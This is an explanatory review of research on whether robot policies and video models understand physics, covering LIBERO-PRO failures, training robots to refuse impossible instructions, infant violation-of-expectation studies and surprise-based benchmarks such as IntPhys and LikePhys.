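The strongest evidence that robot policies use surface heuristics comes from tests that remove something the task depends on. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told policies to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

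The benchmark illustrates these cases without giving a failure rate, but it also measures how success changes when objects move. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the target had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some success until about 0.4. Policies that scored over 90% on the standard LIBERO tasks scored as low as 0.0% on the altered ones. A system that tracked where objects are should have been able to handle a shifted bottle, so memorised positions explain these failures better than a world model does.

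*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the indifference to "xxx", based on the training data. People who record robot demonstrations often repeat one task in one scene, so a policy can infer the instruction from the image alone. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with them.

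They split a policy into a prior and a fit to the words, much as Bayes' rule did for video generators. For an action *a*, an instruction *ℓ* and an image *v*,

*p*(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) = *p*(*a* | *v*) × *p*(*ℓ* | *a*, *v*) / *p*(*ℓ* | *v*)

If the image already determines the instruction, the last two terms cancel and only the prior *p*(*a* | *v*) remains. Information theory sets the same limit:

*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

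The left side measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the image is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is after seeing the image. This uncertainty is zero with one task per scene and about 3.3 bits with ten equally likely tasks.

The results on LIBERO fit this account. Without instructions, the policy succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts on the three sets where each scene has one task. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen, its success rate fell to 9.8%, about what guessing among the ten would give, while the policy with instructions reached 97.4%. So the small gap on the tabletop tasks shows that the benchmark hardly requires language, but it doesn't show that every trained policy ignores instructions.

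Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, distinguish choosing a task from deciding whether to act at all. They tested two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. When instructed to do a task other than the usual one for the starting state, the two versions completed it in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs. When given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", the arm never held still in 400 runs, and the two versions completed some other kitchen task in 61.0% and 73.0% of runs.

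Jang and colleagues count a robot as holding still only if it completes no task, touches nothing and stays within 5 cm of its starting position. By this standard, none of six policies ever held still when the instruction was empty. In the GR00T policies, the instruction determined which task the arm carried out but not whether it moved.

Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others that a policy lacks a world model. A policy that reaches for a bottle that is no longer there has failed to represent the current scene. But a policy told to eat the cheese could open a drawer even if it represented the scene perfectly, because every demonstration it learned from ended in a completed task.

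### Teaching policies to refuse

Developers can add examples of refusal to the training data. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA on pairs of valid and false-premise instructions, where the false-premise ones name objects or conditions absent from the scene. The model detects the false premise, explains the problem in words and can propose an alternative. Detection accuracy rose by 58.89% over the baselines, and successful responses to false premises rose by 27.89%. Hsieh and colleagues report no loss of performance on feasible tasks, so the improvement doesn't come just from refusing feasible instructions as well.

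Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, used a wider range of bad orders. Their system has a VLM that reads the instruction and a separate policy that moves the arm. The VLM outputs either an "act" signal, which carries a description of the goal to the policy, or a "reject" signal, which stops the arm. They trained it on 14,253 defective instructions of six kinds:

- a colour or texture that no object in the scene has
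- a shape or size that no object has
- a missing object
- a movement that the arm can't make
- an unsafe act
- nonsense or an unrelated request.

The benchmark begins each sequence with a defective instruction and counts how many of the next five ordinary tasks the robot completes in a row. RationalVLA averaged 2.26. The best alternative, in which GPT-4o screened instructions for a standard policy without any special training, averaged 1.30.

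RationalVLA's lead comes mainly from understanding unfamiliar wording rather than from refusal. Without the defective instruction, it averaged 2.48 on the same reworded tasks and the other system averaged 1.42. Both systems therefore kept about 91% of their score when the defective instruction came first. Of the six categories, RationalVLA did worst on movements the arm can't make, the one closest to physical impossibility.

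A robot can successfully refuse instructions without any knowledge of physics. Jang and colleagues built a gate that contains no information about what is possible. It compares the first movements a policy plans for the given instruction with those it plans for an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. With one GR00T policy, the gate stopped 98.5% of runs when the instruction was "xxx" and only 1.5% when it was an ordinary one, so *J* is 97 points. With π0.5, it stopped 66% and 22% respectively, so *J* is 44 points, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 96.0% to 73.5%.

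Training can produce a similarly shallow rule. In another experiment, the same researchers replaced 15% of a GR00T policy's training instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and trained it to hold still in response. They trained three such policies with different random seeds. When given empty, vague or nonsense instructions, these policies completed no task in 1,800 runs, though their arms often drifted. Their success rates on ordinary instructions were between 91.5% and 95.0%, close to the 92.5% of a policy without this training.

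The researchers then gave the policies well-formed orders that named absent objects, a kind of bad instruction that the refusal training had left out. All three policies started moving in every run and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, compared with 63.5% without refusal training. The policies had learned a new surface heuristic, which was to recognise text that doesn't look like an order.

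Policies may still be able to learn feasibility despite this result. The training never paired a well-formed order with holding still, so a policy could fit every example by judging only the form of the sentence. Song and colleagues did include well-formed impossible orders, but they tested the same six kinds they trained on. They made many of these orders by changing a word, such as "blue block" to "orange block". If the scenes never contain an orange block, the model can refuse correctly based on the word "orange" alone, without using the image.

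Keeping the instruction fixed while changing the scene would prevent a robot policy from using wording alone to decide when to refuse. "Put the sponge in the cup" is reasonable if the cup is wide, but impossible if it is a thimble-sized espresso cup and the sponge is stiff plastic. A policy that acts in the first scene and abstains in the second must be using the image. It could still have learned only a rule about relative sizes, so a further test would use a kind of impossibility absent from its refusal training, such as balancing a plate on the tip of a cone. If the policy refused that request but stacked the plate on a flat block, the refusal would be much harder to attribute to wording.

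## The violation-of-expectation method in infant research

A five-month-old can't follow instructions or answer questions, so psychologists infer what infants know about objects from how they react to events. The violation-of-expectation (VoE) method compares an infant's reactions to a possible event and a matched impossible one. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, and control experiments rule out simpler explanations, researchers conclude that the infant expected something else to happen.

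The method was a response to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who concluded that infants have no notion of object permanence until about nine months. His evidence was that younger infants don't lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen disappear under it, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. But infants of that age are generally poor at performing one action to make another possible. They might know where the toy is and still fail the test, so researchers needed a test that required no action.

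### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, showed 21 infants a wooden screen that was hinged to the floor of a small stage and moved like a drawbridge. The experiment had four parts:

1. **Habituation:** The screen swung through 180° and back, with nothing in its way. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after two minutes of looking. The trials stopped once looking time over three in a row had fallen to half its initial level or less, which took about seven trials on average.
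2. **Introducing the box:** The infant had two brief views of a yellow box standing behind the flat screen.
3. **Possible event:** The screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120° and swung back.
4. **Impossible event:** The screen rose, hid the box and continued through the full 180°. When it swung back, the box was standing where it had been.

The infants saw the two test events alternately, up to three times each. Observers who could see the infant but not the stage timed how long the infant looked. The illusion was created with a one-way mirror. When the screen reached 120°, a change of lighting switched the view to an identical stage without a box. Adults who didn't know about the illusion noticed only a flicker. The habituation event included the same flicker so that the flicker would not attract attention during the test.

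The infants looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials (*p* = 0.0004 overall). An infant would find this event surprising only if it expected both that the hidden box was still there and that the screen couldn't pass through it, so the result is evidence of permanence and solidity together. Equal looking would have been harder to interpret, because the infants could have lacked either expectation.

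The impossible event was also more visually familiar because it repeated the 180° movement from habituation, while the possible event had a new, shorter movement. Infants usually look longer at new things, so those who attended only to the screen's movement should have looked longer at the possible event.

Infants might also just enjoy watching a longer swing. To check this, the researchers showed 22 other infants the same movements with the box beside the screen's path, so both movements were possible. These infants had no overall preference (*p* = 0.42), although those who saw the 180° movement first looked longer at it in the first pair. The researchers analysed the two experiments separately and didn't test whether the preferences differed between them.

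### What infants do with the object

Infants stare at objects that seem to have behaved impossibly, and they also explore them. In 2015 the psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to pass through a wall, or a toy car that seemed to stay in mid-air without support, and then let them handle the object. These infants explored it more than a new toy, while infants who had seen a possible version of the event had no such preference. Those who had seen the impossible event also tended to bang the ball and drop the car, as if to test whether the ball was solid or the car needed support. A general attraction to novelty could explain why they picked up the object, but not why they treated the ball and the car differently.

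### The familiarity explanation

The psychologist Marshall Haith objected that longer looking can always be explained by something simpler than knowledge, and that infants may feel only a vague unease at odd events. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, proposed and tested a specific alternative. Infants sometimes prefer a familiar event because they haven't finished taking it in, so the infants in the 1985 study may have looked longer at the impossible event because it repeated a movement they were still processing.

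Their model adds up the possible influences on looking time. *L* is the general level of looking, and *P* is the effect of impossibility. *S* is the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, and *B* is the effect of a change in whether the box is present. In the 1985 design, this gives

possible event: *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*

impossible event: *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*

difference (impossible minus possible): 2*P* − 2*S*

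Infants could therefore look longer at the impossible event either because impossibility attracts them (*P* is positive) or because they prefer the familiar movement (*S* is negative). The 1985 test trials alone can't distinguish these explanations.

To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events: the 180° movement without a box, the possible event or the impossible event. They then tested every infant on all three, plus a 120° movement without a box. Adding *P* to a model based on novelty and familiarity explained almost nothing more (*p* = 0.92). The infants who went through the original sequence looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds on average and at the impossible one for 13.9 seconds. This reverses the 1985 result, though the difference wasn't significant. Infants habituated to the impossible event also didn't take longer to lose interest,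 though one might expect them to if it surprised them.

In a second experiment, Bogartz and colleagues gave 52 infants either three or seven trials with a moving screen before the test. After three trials with the 180° movement, infants looked longer at the impossible event, but after seven they looked longer at the possible one. Schilling replicated the 1985 result, then reversed it by first familiarising infants with the 120° movement. Leslie Cohen and Cara Cashon tested older, well-habituated infants and found that they preferred the new movement, with no sign that impossibility mattered.

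These experiments show that prior exposure can produce or reverse the effect, but they don't establish that it did so in the 1985 study. Infants in that study took about seven trials to habituate, and infants in the second experiment preferred the new movement after the same number of trials. The familiarity explanation therefore works only if the 1985 infants took in less per trial. That is possible, since the displays and timing differed, but nobody measured it.

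Bogartz and colleagues also describe an explanation by Meltzoff and Moore that relies on memory instead of familiarity. An infant may remember a box in a certain place and react when the screen lies flat there and no box is visible. The infant would need to remember the earlier scene, but not to believe that the box continued to exist while hidden. The control with the box to one side doesn't rule this out, because the box stayed visible when the screen lay flat. But this explanation doesn't predict that the number of familiarisation trials would matter so much.

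### The defence of the method

Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) defend the method, which Baillargeon helped to invent, in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. They argue that a preference for the familiar 180° movement should have appeared in the control experiment too. Neither control event is impossible, so the difference in looking time there is −2*S* in the model above. Subtracting it from the difference in the main experiment leaves 2*P*, the effect of impossibility. The control is therefore a good answer to the objection in principle, but the 1985 paper didn't report this comparison between the two experiments.

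Their second argument is about how quickly infants habituate. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the rotating-screen experiment with younger infants. Among the 3.5-month-olds, those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who failed to habituate looked equally long at both events. If unfinished processing caused the effect, the infants who failed to habituate should have shown it most.

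Other experiments leave out habituation. In one, a hand released a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed still. Infants aged 4.5 months looked longer when the box was in mid-air, but not if the hand kept hold of it. A preference for something seen earlier in the session can't explain this result. Rarity could still explain it, because infants have seen many boxes resting on things and hardly any floating by themselves.

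Experiments that give infants a hint are better at ruling out rarity as the reason they look longer. In one, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window but didn't appear in the window. Infants aged 5.5 months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit that passed below the window. But if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they looked equally at both events. The test event was the same, so its rarity alone can't explain the difference. Margoni and colleagues argue that infants who saw the hint worked out that one rabbit had stopped behind the screen and a second had come out. Seeing two rabbits beforehand also changes what is familiar, though, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out an explanation based on familiarity.

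Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that psychologists should abandon the method. A simple preference test requires only that infants can tell two pictures apart, whereas VoE also requires assumptions about which features of a complex scene they notice and how they interpret them. Paulus argues that there are too many such features to control. Margoni and colleagues reply that only a few of the alternative explanations are plausible accounts of how infants process events. This reply is reasonable for a simple scene with a screen and a box, but less convincing for one with several actors and objects.

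Even a well-controlled result shows only what infants expect, and their expectations may be wrong. At 7.5 months, infants look longer when a box stays balanced on a narrow support under its middle, although this is physically possible. Margoni and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a faulty rule that at least half of the base needs support. Infants' expectations also develop separately for different situations. At about 3.5 months, they react when a tall object disappears behind a short screen, but they don't react to the same mismatch with a container until about 7.5 months, or with a tube until 14 months.

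### How reliable the effect is

The best recent evidence on reliability comes from pooling existing studies, not from a new replication of the rotating-screen experiment. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Some of the studies concerned objects and others concerned people or animated characters pursuing goals. In each, the researchers measured two differences in looking time:

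VoE effect = unexpected event − expected event

visual novelty effect = expected event − last habituation trial

The VoE effect averaged 2.1 seconds (0.29 standard deviations) and the visual novelty effect 1.7 seconds (0.24). Infants looked longer at the unexpected event in 62 of the 76 studies. One check for publication bias found signs that small studies with weak results were missing, but another found none. Correcting for possible bias reduced the VoE effect to between 0.17 and 0.23 standard deviations, still clearly above zero.

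Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty, but habituation speed didn't predict the VoE effect. This is evidence against incomplete habituation as a general explanation, because infants who had taken in less of the first event should have shown a different VoE effect. It doesn't settle the dispute over the rotating-screen experiment, which isn't among the 76 studies. Kunin and colleagues also had to leave out several papers in which infants preferred familiar or expected events, because those papers lacked the necessary data.

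An effect this small helps explain why individual experiments disagree. If infants' two looking times correlate at about 0.5, a study with one trial of each kind needs more than 90 infants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29. The 1985 experiment had 21 infants, though with several trials each, and the first experiment by Bogartz and colleagues had 36. Studies of that size can easily miss a real effect or overestimate it.

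### From infants to models

VoE doesn't require language, so researchers have also used it with animals. Rooks looked longer at pictures of unsupported objects. The method suits video-prediction models for the same reason. *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* adapts it by training a model only on expected scenes and then having it label new scenes as expected or surprising.

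| Part of the method | With infants | With models | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Introduces the scene and makes one event familiar | A model with fixed weights doesn't learn or get bored between separate clips | Little, but familiarity from the training data can still influence the result |
| Looking time | An indirect and noisy measure that can rise for new or familiar events | A surprise score, computed from the model's predictions or probabilities | The comparison between events, but not the looking itself |
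| Control events | Keep a suspect visual feature but remove the violation; infants tire after a few | Researchers can render thousands of matched pairs and repeat them exactly | Nearly everything, and models allow many more controls |
| Inference from reaction to knowledge | Longer looking suggests an expectation if controls rule out other causes | Higher surprise suggests an expectation under the same condition | The logic and its main weakness, that something else may cause the reaction |

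Interpreting the size of a reaction also requires caution. Margoni and colleagues say that VoE can usually show only whether infants have an expectation, so twice the difference in looking time doesn't mean an event is twice as surprising. Models' scores are more precise, and researchers can collect far more of them, but a larger score still doesn't necessarily mean firmer knowledge of physics.

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, show how a system can react to impossible events without any obvious knowledge of them. They used image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) trained only on still images, and measured how irregularly these numbers changed from frame to frame in matched pairs of videos. By combining several encoders, they identified the impossible video in 98.3% of pairs on one benchmark and 93.3% on another. They say they do not claim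 that the encoders represent physics.

They also compared one encoder's signal with brain recordings from adults who watched one object go behind a screen and two come out. Both signals rose after the impossible reappearance. While the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high, consistent with people keeping track of them, but the encoder's signal fell to nearly zero. The encoder could therefore react to the visible result without tracking anything behind the screen, much as Meltzoff and Moore suggested infants might.

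The hint experiment with the rabbits offers a way to test for such tracking in a model. A researcher could show a video-prediction model one ball going behind a screen and two coming out, and compare this with a version that has the same ending but first reveals a second ball already behind the screen. If the model tracks hidden objects, its surprise at the second ball should be lower when the opening has revealed it. A third version, which shows the extra ball beside the screen and then removes it from the scene, would test whether just seeing two balls is enough to lower the surprise.

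## Measuring surprise in video models

Researchers measure a video-prediction model's surprise in five steps:

1. Show the model the opening frames of a clip.
2. Have it predict what follows.
3. Measure the distance between the prediction and what the clip actually shows.
4. Repeat this along the clip and combine the distances into one score.
5. Do the same with the other clip of the matched pair and compare the two scores.

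The model gets the pair right if the impossible clip has the higher score.

### The surprise score

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* applies this procedure to V-JEPA, which has two main parts. An encoder turns video into lists of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor fills in the representation of whatever the model can't see. In training, the hidden parts are large blocks of the picture. In the test, they are the frames still to come. For a short window of video that starts at frame *t*, surprise is

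*S*ₜ = ‖*p*(*f*(past)) − *g*(future)‖₁

- *past* is the opening frames of the window, and *future* is the rest of it. The windows were 16 or 32 frames long.
- *f* is the encoder, applied to the past frames only.
- *g* is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It processes the whole window, but only its output for the future frames counts.
- *p* is the predictor.
- ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers.

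The researchers moved the window along two frames at a time and took either the average or the maximum of *S*ₜ as the clip's score. The formula also works for a model that predicts pixels, with pixels in place of the representation. But such a model has to predict every leaf and shadow accurately, whereas an encoder can learn to leave out unpredictable details.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one clip but not in the other. The table gives invented scores for this pair of clips in a plain room and in a cluttered one, with each clip scored over four windows.

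| Clip | Surprise in each window | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain room, possible | 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Plain room, impossible | 0.50, 0.52, 0.66, 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Cluttered room, possible | 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Cluttered room, impossible | 0.59, 0.60, 0.70, 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The impossible clip has the higher average in both rooms, so pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs the model gets right, is 100%. Guessing would give 50%.

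Judging clips one at a time is harder because it takes a single threshold for all of them. The cluttered room is harder to predict, so its possible clip has a higher average (0.60) than the impossible clip in the plain room (0.55), and no threshold on the averages can sort the clips correctly. The maximum captures the spike at the violation, so a threshold of 0.63 on the maximum sorts all four correctly.

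On clips testing object permanence, V-JEPA's average surprise was only about 0.008 higher for the impossible clip than for its possible partner, while averages varied between clips with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016. On a larger test set, comparing averages gave the wrong answer for 0.28% of permanence pairs. The single-clip error rate, which is the chance that a random possible clip scores higher than a random impossible one, was 38.3% using average surprise and 19.2% using maximum surprise. A model with near-perfect pairwise accuracy may therefore still be poor at detecting impossible events in single clips.

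### Four clips per scene

One movement might be harder for a model to predict than another regardless of the physics, just as infants might enjoy a longer swing of the screen. The original IntPhys benchmark, a set of simulated scenes whose design later tests have copied, controls for this by making four clips of each scene. Bordes and colleagues illustrate the design with a silver ball that rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way.

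| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the path | Impossible | Possible |

Each movement is possible in one row and impossible in the other. A model whose surprise score is always higher for a change of course gets the first row right and the second row wrong, so its accuracy is 50%.

### V-JEPA's results

In results from early 2025, V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, whose simulated scenes cover more principles, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. The researchers also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to choose the impossible clip from each pair. All three scored only slightly better than untrained networks.

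The untrained networks are a useful control because they should score 50% if the clips in a pair differ only in their physics. The table lists the principles on which a smaller version of V-JEPA, trained five times on tutorial videos, was reliably better than the untrained networks.

| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
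| IntPhys | Permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Unchanging shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no reliable advantage on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. It therefore did best on tests of whether an object is still there and looks the same, and worst on tests of how objects affect one another. The researchers suggest that collisions are rare in the training videos and that the model's frame rate is too low to capture them. The InfLevel failures may also occur because those clips depend on an earlier scene that shows, for example, whether a container has a bottom, and V-JEPA processes only three or four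 seconds at a time.

Some of the scores are also slightly inflated. For GRASP and InfLevel, the researchers chose the number of past frames that gave the best result for each principle on the test itself. V-JEPA still beat chance with the same setting throughout. On IntPhys, they avoided this choice by taking the lowest surprise across all settings, which also filters out spikes caused by ordinary events, such as a new object entering the picture.

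The researchers then varied how they trained the model and measured the effect on IntPhys:

- **Training task:** hiding random patches instead of large blocks cost only about 5 points, although it costs about 20 on ordinary video classification. Training the model specifically to predict the future made it slightly worse.
- **Training data:** tutorial videos worked best. Clips of people handling objects, which might seem the most relevant, left the model almost at chance.
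- **Amount of data:** 128 hours of different tutorial videos, shown repeatedly, were enough for more than 70% on every principle.
- **Size:** a model with 115 million parameters still scored above 85%.

They conclude that predicting in a learned representation is the key to acquiring intuitive physics, and that a model needs no built-in notion of objects to do so. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 supports the first claim only weakly, because the two models also differ in training data. Bordes and colleagues later tested NVIDIA's Cosmos, whose internal representation is designed for reconstructing images, and it scored 85.4% on IntPhys.

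The 98% may also be misleading. On the larger IntPhys test set, V-JEPA made no errors on pairs testing whether objects keep their shape, even when the shape changed behind a screen. People got 16% of those hidden cases wrong. A model that beats people by this much on an everyday skill may be using cues that people don't notice.

Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, report a "rendering shortcut" in the original benchmark, which they rebuilt without it. On the new version, the best models they tested reached about 70.8%. These included V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, which had scored 87.2% on the original. Untrained networks stayed near 51%, so the shortcut can't be a cue that any network picks up. But a large part of the earlier scores probably came from it, and the experiments on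 training used the same clips. About 71% is still well above chance, so some evidence for intuitive physics remains, though it is weaker than before.

### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because models had nearly solved the original. The new benchmark covers permanence, solidity, continuity and unchanging shape, and keeps the four-clip design. Its scenes are more realistic, with natural lighting and detailed backgrounds. Objects go out of view when an obstacle blocks them or the camera turns away, and they stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks, which makes greater demands on memory.

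The main set has 1,012 videos in 253 scenes. A held-out set has another 344 videos, and the researchers haven't released its answers. The results in the table are from August 2025.

| System | Type | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Prediction | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| V-JEPA | Prediction | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Prediction | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
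| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | Prediction | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 53.8% | 53.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Language model | 52.3% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | Language model | 52.3% | 49.1% | not reported |
| People | | 96.4% | 92.4% | not reported |

The main-set scores are slightly too high, because most models had about a dozen runs with different settings and the table shows each model's best. Each held-out score comes from a single run. V-JEPA 2's 56.4% corresponds to 97 of 172 pairs, and random guessing would score at least that high about one time in 18.

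People also had the harder task of rating videos one at a time, after seeing ten ordinary examples. Their score combines three ratings by majority vote. The prediction models scored slightly closer to chance when they judged single videos.

Bordes and colleagues think memory is a major reason for the low scores. Camera movement doesn't seem to be one, since V-JEPA 2 scored no better when the camera stayed still. Its results for individual principles ranged from 46.2% for solidity with a fixed camera to 75.0% for continuity with a moving one. These subsets are small, and each figure is again the best of several runs, so the 75.0% may be partly luck. V-JEPA's fall from 98.3% to 53.8% could reflect the missing shortcut as much as the longer waits and busier scenes.

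### Pairs that need both sound and sight

Villar-Corrales and colleagues also introduce IntPhys-X, in which a model has to match a sound to one of two videos, or a video to one of two sounds. For example, it might get a video of three drum strikes and two recordings, one with two beats and one with three. Each video or sound is ordinary by itself and only the wrong combination is impossible, so a model can't succeed by detecting something strange in the picture.

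Nine of the tests compare simple properties such as the number of events, their timing, an object's size, its material, and where a sound comes from. The tests use both simulated and real recordings for every property except sound location, which uses only simulated ones. Most of the models answer by comparing representations or replying to a question, but AVJ-WM uses surprise. It predicts how a scene will look and sound, then chooses the option that reduces its prediction error more.

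On real recordings, AVJ-WM scored 88.2% on timing and 80.7% on counting, the best results of any model, but on simulated recordings it scored 43.5% and 48.0%. Counting drumbeats is the same task whether a drummer or a computer produces them, so the model's grasp of these properties depends on familiar-looking footage. On size, AVJ-WM was at or near chance in both kinds of recording.

Across all nine tests, the best representation model averaged 65.5%, about the same as Gemini-4 Argon at 65.3%, while people averaged 94.8%. In a harder test called 3-Cups, a model first learns which sounds go with which movements of three cups, then has to infer from a sequence of sounds where a hidden ball ends up. No model beat chance, while people scored 84.4%. Unlike the counting test, 3-Cups requires tracking an unseen state through several steps, which a world model should be able to do.

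### Asking a generator without asking it to generate

Video generators seldom report surprise, but diffusion models can provide something similar. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, take a matched pair of simulated clips, add the same random noise to both and have the generator's network predict the noise. The network is generally better at this for clips that the model finds likely. For each clip, the researchers calculate

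*L* = average of ‖ε − ε(*z*ₜ, *c*)‖²

Here ε is the noise they added, and ε(*z*ₜ, *c*) is the network's prediction of it from the noisy clip *z*ₜ and the prompt *c*. They average over ten noise levels. The model gets a pair wrong if *L* is at least as high for the possible clip as for the impossible one. The Plausibility Preference Error is the share of pairs the model gets wrong, or 100% minus pairwise accuracy.

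This test avoids the instruction-following problem because the researchers supply both clips themselves and pair them with the same ordinary prompt, such as "a pendulum swinging". It can show which swing a generator assigns a higher likelihood, even if the generator would ignore a request for an impossible swing or draw it badly. It also needs no raters. Changing the prompt's wording or the guidance strength made little difference. However, the test requires access to the network's noise predictions, so outsiders can't run it on commercial generators such as Veo.

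Yuan and colleagues tested twelve open generators on twelve kinds of scene. The average error ranged from 43.6% to 60.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows results for five of the generators on four kinds of scene.

| Generator | Pendulum | Falling droplet | Waving cloth | River | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 21.7% | 40.0% | 77.1% | 68.0% | 43.6% |
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 13.3% | 15.0% | 34.3% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
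| CogVideoX-5B | 65.0% | 53.3% | 81.4% | 40.0% | 49.8% |
| Mochi 1 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.9% | 44.0% | 51.9% |
| AnimateDiff | 51.7% | 63.3% | 78.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% |

The averages hide large differences between scenes. Wan 2.1 got most pendulums and droplets right but most rivers wrong. On the waving cloth, eight of the twelve generators had errors above 75%, much worse than guessing, because they consistently assigned the impossible cloth a higher likelihood. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible events are visually simpler than possible ones. In several of the cloth clips, for example, part of the fabric freezes, and noise is probably easier to remove from a still patch than from a fluttering one. Visual complexity could also explain a low error on another scene, if the violation there makes the picture more complicated.

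Some evidence links the measure to physics in generated footage. People rated 120 clips from each model for physical consistency, and the resulting ranking correlated with the *LikePhys* ranking at 0.44 (Kendall's τ), which means about 72% of pairs of models were in the same order in both. VideoPhy, an existing automatic judge, had a correlation of 0.39 with the human ranking. Larger models and longer clips also tended to give lower errors.

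These results cast some doubt on the claim that generators substitute ordinary events because they have strong physical priors. *LikePhys* found at most a weak preference for correct physics in each of the twelve models, including Mochi 1, which was the best at producing impossible scenes in the benchmark by Bai and colleagues. However, the test clips are plain computer graphics, and a generator's preference for correct physics may be stronger in scenes that resemble its training footage. Newer commercial generators may also differ.

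### Reacting to change or to impossibility

A teleporting object changes the picture suddenly, so a model's surprise could come from the sudden change instead of the broken law. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *LeWorldModel*. Their model has only 15 million parameters and learns from recordings of an agent acting in a simple simulated environment. It predicts a representation of the next frame from the frames so far and the agent's action. They compared its surprise in three versions of the same recording: one unaltered, one in which an object suddenly changes colour, and one in which objects jump to random places.

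In all three environments, surprise rose sharply when objects jumped (*p* < 0.01). The rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. The model therefore doesn't react equally to every abrupt change.

The colour change may not be a fair control. An object that suddenly turns from red to blue also violates intuitive physics, and GRASP counts it as a violation. The model may also have learned to ignore colour, because colour doesn't help it predict where things will move. In a stricter control, the agent's action would move the object the same distance. If the model represents how actions move objects, its surprise should be low in that case and high when the object jumps by itself.

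GEOPHYS, with which Internò and colleagues track how irregularly a still-image encoder's output changes between frames, provides a different kind of control. One of its measures is the turning angle between successive changes:

θₜ = arccos( *v*ₜ · *v*ₜ₊₁ / (‖*v*ₜ‖ ‖*v*ₜ₊₁‖) )

Here *v*ₜ is the change in the encoder's output from frame *t* to frame *t* + 1. A smooth event gives small angles, and a sudden jump gives a large one.

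The four encoders, each used alone, identified the impossible clip in 77.6% to 80.8% of *LikePhys* pairs, compared with 56.4% for the best video generator. An image encoder does not represent motion, so many of the violations in *LikePhys* must leave a visible irregularity that a model can detect without modeling physics. On IntPhys 2, the encoders scored 58.8% to 61.7%, a little above V-JEPA 2. These scores are uncertain because the encoder with 61.7% gets only 50% to 53% when its results are broken down by difficulty.

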